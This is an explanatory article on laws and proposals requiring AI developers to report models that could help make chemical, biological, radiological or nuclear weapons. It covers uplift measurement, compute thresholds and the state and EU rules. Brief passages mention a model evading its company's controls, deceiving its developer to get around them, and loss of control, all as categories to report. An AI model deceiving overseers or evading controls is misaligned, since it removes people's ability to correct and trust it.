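# Reporting thresholds for AI models that can help develop weapons

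## What is a weapons-capability reporting threshold?

A weapons-capability reporting threshold is a level of ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model's developer must tell a government about the model. Lawmakers are concerned about models' ability to help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The threshold doesn't make the model illegal, and most of the debate is about what should trigger a report.

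The duty would fall on companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and can write text, produce software and answer scientific questions. Because that description is too vague for a statute, most laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study largely by Amazon staff, gives usable definitions of the four weapon types based on how they cause harm. Chemical weapons harm through the toxic action of a substance on the body. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that organisms make, to cause disease or death. Radiological weapons use radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons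 release the energy of fission or fusion. The study considered only attacks aimed at 100 or more casualties. A law needs some minimum of this kind, because poisoning one person is also an attack with a toxic chemical.

### Uplift and baseline

The danger a model poses depends on how much more a person can achieve with it than without it, a difference called uplift. Reciting a chemistry textbook does not make a model dangerous, since anyone can borrow the textbook. The tools and knowledge that the person is assumed to have anyway are the baseline. Gupta and colleagues use only public tools as their baseline, chiefly an ordinary search engine. Anthropic did much the same in early trials, where one group planned with basic internet resources and another also had Anthropic's Claude model.

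Suppose 200 people with a little college science attempt the same written planning exercise. Half of them have a search engine, and expert graders find 10 of their 100 plans workable. The other half also have the new model, and the graders find 25 of their 100 plans workable. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5.

Now suppose that the comparison group also had last year's model, which anyone can download, and that 22 of their plans passed. The new model's users still score 25, so the uplift falls to 3 points. If the participants were working specialists, perhaps 90 in each group would pass and there would be no uplift. Uplift therefore depends on the model, the people tested and the baseline, and a legal rule that doesn't specify all three doesn't fully define what it measures. It also matters whether uplift is measured in points or as a ratio, because a rise from 1 workable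 plan in 100 to 3 in 100 triples the success rate but adds only two points.

### Capability, misuse and incident

A developer might need to make three kinds of report. It would make a capability report if its testers found that a model can give a dangerous kind of help, a misuse report if its monitoring staff caught a user trying to get such help, and an incident report if something had gone wrong, such as the theft of a model or an attack involving one.

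People in the field do not always separate capabilities, near misses and incidents. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, lists "capabilities of concern" separately from threats such as hostile actors and their methods. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* distinguishes "AI incidents", which are actual harms, from "AI hazards", which are potential dangers. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harms and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House on June 25, 2026, puts capabilities, near misses and incidents in one list.

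For a warning system, the important difference between capability, misuse and incident reports is how early they can be made. A company can discover a capability before anyone outside has used the model, but it can report misuse only after other people have access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company said it had banned the accounts, but did not assert that the scientists intended harm. Catching a user in time may well prevent that user's attack, but the company may have missed other users. Incident reports come later still, because even a near miss can be reported only after most of the events leading towards harm have happened. Only a capability report can reliably come before any harm, and only if the developer tests the model before giving people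 access.

### What a duty to report leaves alone

A duty to report is weaker than licensing, pre-release approval or a halt. A company that only has to report may carry on after sending its report, unless another law prevents it. Under licensing, a company needs permission before it may do a certain kind of work. Under pre-release approval, it may build any model but needs a regulator's consent before releasing each one. A halt is an order to stop training, releasing or running a model.

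Bills often combine several of these powers, which is one reason for the confusion. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill whose text is dated July 22, would require developers to report AI incidents. It would also let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). At the start of December 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was reportedly reworking the bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

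Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a more specific threshold. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but the department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. The risk would have to be near-term and large enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

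Voluntary testing is also different, because officials may learn a great deal, but only about the models that companies choose to submit. An executive order of June 2026 asked US companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. As CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or even confirm that a company took part.

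A law that contains both a reporting duty and a power to halt needs a different threshold for each. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the reporting threshold should be lower, with a significant buffer between the two. She was writing about a hypothetical government-run AI project, where technical staff would report to the project's leadership, but the reasoning also applies to laws. If a report arrives at the same time as the grounds for a halt, nobody has time to prepare.

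### The seven elements of a reporting trigger

The level is only one part of what a law has to fix. The full legal condition, here called the reporting trigger, has seven elements, and an invented rule shows them all at work:

> A company that has trained a frontier model and earns more than $500 million a year must notify the commerce ministry within seven days of having good reason to believe that the model meets the reporting threshold. A model meets the threshold if it raises the share of non-experts who pass a weapons-planning test by at least 10 percentage points over internet search alone. The ministry may then test the model itself. A company that fails to notify the ministry owes a fine for each day of delay.

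| Element | In the invented rule | What the drafters have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developer | A frontier-model company with revenue above $500 million | Whether small firms, or firms that modify someone else's model, fall under the rule |
| Measured quantity | The share of non-experts who pass a planning test, compared with internet search | Whether to measure uplift itself, the quality of the model's answers or a cheaper stand-in |
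| Level | 10 percentage points | How much is enough, and whether it varies by weapon type |
| Standard of evidence | Good reason to believe | Whether a suspicion will do, or a preliminary test, or only a confirmed result |
| Deadline | Seven days | Which event starts the clock |
| Recipient | The commerce ministry | Who reads the report, and who else may see it |
| Consequence | A government test, and a daily fine for silence | What a report sets in motion, and what failure to report costs |

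Real rules often leave parts of a threshold unspecified. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, described a dangerous model partly as one "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. That wording suggests a quantity to measure, but "substantially" does not specify a level to test against. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the order never required companies to run specific tests or to report when particular capabilities emerged.

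The elements also affect one another. A seven-day deadline is less strict if the standard of evidence is a confirmed result from a large human trial, because the company may have known for a long time that something was wrong before the seven days begin. US securities law has a similar structure. According to a CNA news report of September 16, 2026, public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident if they determine that it matters to investors, so much depends on that determination. The level of the threshold and the consequence of a report are also linked. A low level that produces a fair number of false alarms may be tolerable if a report leads only to a confidential conversation, but few companies would accept that level if each report could take a product off the market.

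### The case for a duty

Developers are the first to see a model's new capabilities because they have it before anyone else and can test it without the safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, that keep ordinary users from getting dangerous help. No general US federal law requires them to report what they find. According to CNA's report, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless there is a specific legal trigger, such as a data breach, an effect on investors or consumer harm.

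Governments know things about weapons that companies do not, including much of what is needed to judge how serious a developer's test result is. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because US law has kept design information secret since 1946. A company whose staff lack security clearances may be unable to judge whether a model's answer to a design question is correct. It also cannot know whether a group under surveillance is stuck at the step the model would help with.

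*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument from time furthest. It proposes a government coordinator that would receive reports privately and pass the important ones to agencies able to act. An agency could press companies that make custom DNA to screen customer requests better. It could also order tests of other models trained at a similar scale to find out whether the capability is widespread, require stronger protection against theft of the reported model, or warn allied governments.

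A reporting threshold works only while hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues expect that period to end, because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper each year and more developers can afford it. Early reports should therefore be confidential, since a public announcement would remove the first protection by revealing that the capability exists.

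Companies can brief governments without a law requiring it, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes informal exchanges about novel capabilities or early findings from adversarial testing. But the company decides when to brief them and what to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and elsewhere, found several disincentives to sharing information with governments. Voluntary reporting is least dependable when a finding is most awkward for the company, so the case for requiring reports is strongest in those cases. But a report does no good if no agency is responsible for acting on it, and the same paper found that it was unclear who in the US government was responsible for some AI risks.

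### The main doubt

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet say precisely what developers should report, or measure it in a way that others will accept. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained independently that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Vague definitions can lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, which overwhelms the agency, and others to hold back because they are unsure whether the law protects a given report. The paper assumes that evaluation techniques exist and will improve, and does not try to solve the measurement problem itself, so its case for early warning depends on unfinished work.

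Gupta and colleagues point out that studies of CBRN uplift differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which attacks they cover, what baseline they use, how they score the plans and what result they treat as decisive. In their own study, non-experts in biology had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject, while for nuclear weapons they set no minimum. Another team could reasonably make different choices and get a different result.

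The study found expert-level instruction across the weapon types by one measure, but it confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. On the same tests, a reporting law based on the quality of instruction might have required reports on several weapon types, while one based on uplift would have required a report only on radiological weapons.

More testing does not always show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that evaluations had clearly placed its 2025 models below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It said the evidence is no longer certain for its current models, and that it had added stronger safeguards as a precaution. If reporting required proof that a model had crossed the threshold, a developer in that position would have nothing to report.

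## Why did the first rules count computing power?

Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 was the first federal attempt to make AI developers report on models that might help people build weapons. In practice, a company had to report once it used more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model, regardless of what the model could do.

### The 2023 order

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), did contain a capability test. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts with CBRN weapons. A model could meet this definition whatever its safeguards, even if its developer had trained it to refuse every dangerous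 request.

A company cannot apply that definition without testing its model, and in 2023 there was no agreed test. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to set "technical conditions" for reporting and supplied temporary ones: 10^26 operations for any model, and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

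The rule addressed weapons in what it required companies to report. Companies above the threshold had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance on testing, these results had to include any findings on whether the model could make it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons. This temporary clause did not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

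### The Commerce Department's proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office best known for export controls, had the job of turning the order into a regulation. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and that September it proposed a permanent rule. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email the Bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

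The questions had to cover the company's training plans, its protections against theft and sabotage, who owned and held the finished model, and its red-team results. The Bureau could also ask about anything else that affected safety or national security. After its first notice, a company with nothing new to report would still have to say so for seven quarters in a row.

A compute threshold can give officials early warning. Under this schedule, a notice due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15, so officials could have learned of a large model months before its training began. Information about whether the model could help develop weapons would have come much later, once there was a model to test.

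The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use were below the 10^26 threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. It left biological models to a separate survey.

Opponents objected to the proposal's legal basis as well as its burden. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called this an abuse of the act and argued that the rule could stifle innovation and threaten companies' confidential information.

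The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the commerce regulations, but that part still ended at section 702.6 on July 20, 2026, according to the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online text.

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the order ended. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a January 2025 rule required a license to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department has since declined to enforce that rule, although the law firm Pillsbury advises exporters that it remains legally in effect. California and New York also use 10^26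 in their frontier AI laws.

### The European threshold

The European Union chose a figure ten times lower. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk.

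Besides giving notice, developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

### How to count the operations

A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, at a cost of about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

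training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over the reporting threshold in the 2023 order.

The computing power used in training can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that speed, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, such as 53,000 chips running for ten weeks. Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company can count chips and weeks without knowing anything about the model's design, so it can check the developer's figure.

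Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

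### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure currently available for initially sorting models. Scaling laws relate the computing power used in training to how well a model predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to perform better on other tasks. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can't test a model's capabilities until it exists. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model. And since compute costs money, the reporting duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

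Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method for counting operations, so companies could dispute the exact total. The Commerce proposal resolved one ambiguity by counting a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. Without such a convention, two honest companies could report totals that differed by a factor of two. But the compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so an error of that size equaled only six months of growth.

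The harder problem is that compute is only loosely linked to a model's ability to help develop weapons. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. Regulators can't tell from an operation count what a model learned. If two developers each used 10^26 operations, but one included detailed biology papers in the training data and the other removed them, the law would treat the two models alike.

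### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the reduction at about threefold a year, an estimate from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). At that rate, training that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 27) in October 2026. A developer could then match the older model and stay well below both the American and the European thresholds.

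The price falls even faster because each dollar also buys more computing power, about 1.3 times as much each year according to *Mechanisms to Verify*. If both trends held, the cost of reaching a given ability would fall almost fourfold a year, and a $100 million training run would cost about $1.7 million three years later.

Nobody knows precisely how fast training efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the slow end of that range, a performance level that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in three years, which is still above the European threshold. At the fast end, it would take 6.8 × 10^23. A legislature setting a threshold three years ahead would face a 25-fold uncertainty from this cause alone.

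Later work suggests the trend is less regular. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. The gains were also much larger for big models than for small ones. An average based on two large jumps is a poor guide to when the next one will come, and the next jump may help small developers less than large ones.

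*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of ability and estimates how much ability rises each year when the computing power used for training stays the same. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Because the highest estimate is sixteen times the lowest, any automatic timetable for lowering a threshold is hard to defend.

Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. As training gets cheaper, more companies exceed any threshold, including smaller ones for whom the paperwork is a burden. Heim and Koessler therefore see reasons to move a threshold in either direction, and a law needs to include some power to amend it.

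### Capable models below the line

Distillation is one way to make a smaller model more capable with little extra computing power. A developer has a strong model produce worked answers, then trains the smaller model on them. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 reasoning model, to train several smaller models, including one based on Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek reported that this model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would have taken about 8 × 10^20 operations, or about 0.02% of the roughly 3.5 × 10^24 used to train the original Qwen model.

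Even a broad count does not solve this. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, include the compute used to generate artificial training data. But producing those examples took far less compute than training the model that generated them. Adding all the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, would bring the smaller model's total to about 7 × 10^24, still under 10^25.

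A count of training compute can also miss improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They nevertheless recommended leaving this work out of the count, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute as the main run. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the company said it had run reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, on the scale of the main training run.

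Users can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computing power to reason. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model did better on hard problems when it had longer to reason before answering. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs roughly 2 × 10^16 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, which is one five-billionth of the 10^26 training threshold. The threshold does not count operations from use, and even a heavy user would add almost nothing to the total if it did.

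The clearest gap in the thresholds concerns specialised biological models. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2 in February 2025. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model, in June 2024 and reported that training it took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Both models are above the revoked American threshold for biological models and far below the other two.

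| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |

The legal definitions also fit biological models badly. The 2023 order described a dual-use model as useful across a wide range of contexts, which a protein model is not. The order's temporary 10^23 threshold still applied to biological models. The European presumption covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised model might not be covered, however much compute it was trained with.

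Lowering the threshold would not be enough to identify dangerous biological models, however. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, which affects the risk but hardly changes the number of training operations. Biological models also tend to need users who already know biology, so a test of non-experts, the group named in the 2023 order, could easily miss how much the models help.

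### Using compute to decide who must test

Compute can still be used to decide which models need closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it as an initial filter, arguing that compute and capability thresholds have different functions and cannot replace each other. Heim and Koessler reach the same conclusion. In a weapons-reporting law, a company whose planned model exceeded the compute threshold would have to test it for dangerous capabilities. The company would have to file a weapons report only if the result was above the capability threshold.

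The filter can then be set fairly low, because the developer of a harmless model caught by it only has to do a round of testing. A threshold of 10^24 would have caught every model in the table. It would also catch a growing number of smaller companies, so the first tests would have to be cheap, with expensive human trials only for models that did well on them.

The rules need other criteria to cover some models. A law could require tests of any model, whatever its size, that was distilled from one that had already crossed the capability threshold. It could also set a separate threshold for biological models, as the 2023 order did. Drafters would then have to specify how much biological data makes a model biological. The order's threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on such data, and a developer could avoid it by mixing in enough ordinary text.

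## What must developers report under the laws in force?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make large AI developers assess whether their models could help people make CBRN weapons. Developers must publish some of what they find or send it to officials. But none of these laws requires a developer to tell the government, within a fixed number of days, that a model has crossed a weapons-capability level defined by the government.

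### Which rules already apply

In December 2026, only the Californian and European rules applied. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators later replaced most of its text. The amended version, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

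Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It is unclear when incident reporting begins. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the date as January 1, 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before its final passage, sets that date for safety frameworks and audits but not for incident reports.

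The three state laws share a template that has effectively become a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The EU AI Act sets general duties for models above its lower compute threshold, and a Code of Practice explains one way to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

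| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Covered developers | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
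| Report at release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Model report to the European AI Office, under the Code |
| Regular report | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | Updated model report, at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with exceptions |
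| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

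All three states also require developers to notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### "Expert-level assistance"

The state laws describe the weapons danger in identical words. A model poses a catastrophic risk if there is a foreseeable and material risk that it will contribute to a disaster by giving someone "expert-level assistance" in the "creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

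None of the three laws defines "expert-level". It could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that is useful even to an expert. A model could meet the first standard well before the second, because a clear and correct explanation may help a beginner a great deal without helping a specialist.

The laws define the baseline more specifically by excluding the risk from information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the legal term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. The baseline therefore includes library books and web pages but not last year's downloadable AI model. In the earlier invented example, the relevant uplift would be the 15 points over internet search, not the 3 points over the older model. However, the exclusion covers only information. A model that finds the mistake in someone's own work may give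 help that no public source offers, even if it reveals no secret facts.

All this wording determines which risks developers have to consider. It doesn't set a level at which they must report.

### Each developer chooses its own thresholds

Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York requires this description "in detail". No state law sets a minimum standard for the thresholds themselves, so two companies with identical test results may have different duties. A model that raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points would cross one company's threshold of 10 points but not another's of 20.

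The thresholds have legal force once a company adopts them. As Kodama and Chen explain, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promises stronger safeguards above a certain level in its framework therefore has to provide them. The company may change that level, but under all three laws it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

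A developer could use this mechanism to commit itself to reporting a model's capabilities, though the law doesn't require that commitment. If it promised in its framework to notify the state within five days of a model crossing a weapons threshold, breaking that promise would violate the law.

### How a weapons finding could reach a state

Suppose a large developer in California tests a new model on April 10 and finds that it crosses the company's own weapons threshold. Its staff start using the model internally that month, and the company releases it on September 15.

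The first possible report is the periodic summary that a large developer must send to the Office of Emergency Services. It covers any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" and is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If the next summary were due at the end of June, the state might learn of the result 11 weeks after the test.

It might not, though, because most weapons tests examine what outside users could do after release. Internal use raises other dangers, such as an employee misusing the model or the model evading the company's controls. A company could reasonably conclude that its April result was about outside users and leave it out of the summary. California also lets the company choose the alternative schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

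The summaries are still the closest thing in the state laws to a capability report. They go directly to officials, can arrive before a model's release, and are confidential. In California, only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and they are exempt from the public-records law. A legislature could turn them into capability reports by requiring weapons assessments of unreleased models and setting a deadline that starts with the test result.

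The transparency report covers the weapons test more clearly but is due later. The company must publish it by September 15, more than five months after the test. It must summarize the company's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A model or system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model, can serve as the report. If the company never released the model to outsiders, it would not have to publish a transparency report.

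Publication is also a poor way to report this kind of finding, because an early warning needs to be confidential. The state laws let companies redact material to protect public safety or national security. A company must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, but California does not require it to send the full text to the state. The company could therefore keep the important part of a weapons finding to itself. In the EU, by contrast, developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

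Other provisions could expose a company that stays silent. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so after the April test it could not lawfully call the model harmless unless it believed this in good faith and on reasonable grounds. California also protects employees responsible for managing risk if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. The government would depend on an employee to judge the danger serious enough and come forward.

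From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Under the General Assembly's version of the law, the auditor may see unredacted documents and must report material departures from the law's requirements. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own weapons threshold. But an annual audit is too slow for early warning, and it does not cover whether the company's threshold was sensible.

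New York's law leaves more room for a future reporting rule because its new office may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. Officials might use that power to request prompt notice of weapons findings, although the law's examples concern incident information, sharing plans and safety frameworks. A company could argue that such a large new duty needs a vote by the legislature.

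### Incident reports have a high bar

The state laws set firmer deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, but most of these incidents involve actual harm. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. They must also report cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

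Theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a model that could help make a biological weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft as such an incident until someone was hurt. The EU Code is stricter about theft. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters.

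Misuse that a company catches early usually falls below the state reporting threshold too. If a company's monitoring staff found a customer using its model to plan a chemical attack and the police arrested him before he hurt anyone, the catastrophic risk would have caused no harm. The company might well call the police, but it would not have to file a report under the definition of a critical safety incident.

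### Where the European rules come nearest

Article 52 of the AI Act is closest in form to a capability trigger, because it sets a capability level in law and a fixed deadline for reporting. Developers must give notice within two weeks once a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the abilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. But the definition concerns general ability, which the Act presumes from training compute. A model could meet it through mathematics and programming while having little knowledge of weapons.

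The Code of Practice comes closest in substance to a reporting threshold for weapons capabilities. Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN, cyber offense, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what its models can do. Its safety framework, which goes to the EU's AI Office, must also estimate when the company expects to have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. None of the state laws requires such a forecast.

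Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a model report explaining its risk assessment and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must give the AI Office a copy, normally unredacted, by the time the model goes on the market. After release, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting those risks. It must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of finalizing it.

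This duty to update is the closest the Code comes to a trigger based on weapons capability. Suppose a company released a model after concluding that it was below the company's biological-weapons tier, but later tests showed that the model was above that tier. If the original justification depended on the model staying below the tier, the company would have to update its report and tell the AI Office about the change.

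This is still not a report on the crossing itself. The company chose the tier, and the five-day deadline starts when it finishes the update, not when it gets the test result. Under the Code, the company only has to finish the update within a reasonable time. If it had already installed safeguards strong enough for the higher tier, it could argue that its justification still held and that it didn't need to update immediately. The AI Office might not learn of a crossing during development until the company was ready to sell the model.

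The Code gives officials better evidence than the state laws do because it sets standards for the tests. Kodama and Chen report that it calls for evaluators to have adequate access to the model, which may include a version with minimal safeguards, and recommends giving them at least 20 business days with it before release. Signatories should also use independent external evaluators unless the new model qualifies as similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one. California requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators but sets no minimum access or testing time.

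### The first year of California's law

Two studies from autumn 2026 broadly support California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

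But Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They leave basic questions, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, to be decided at the start of implementation. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the answers, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report's judgments therefore call for some care, although contributors joined both the regulator and the companies.

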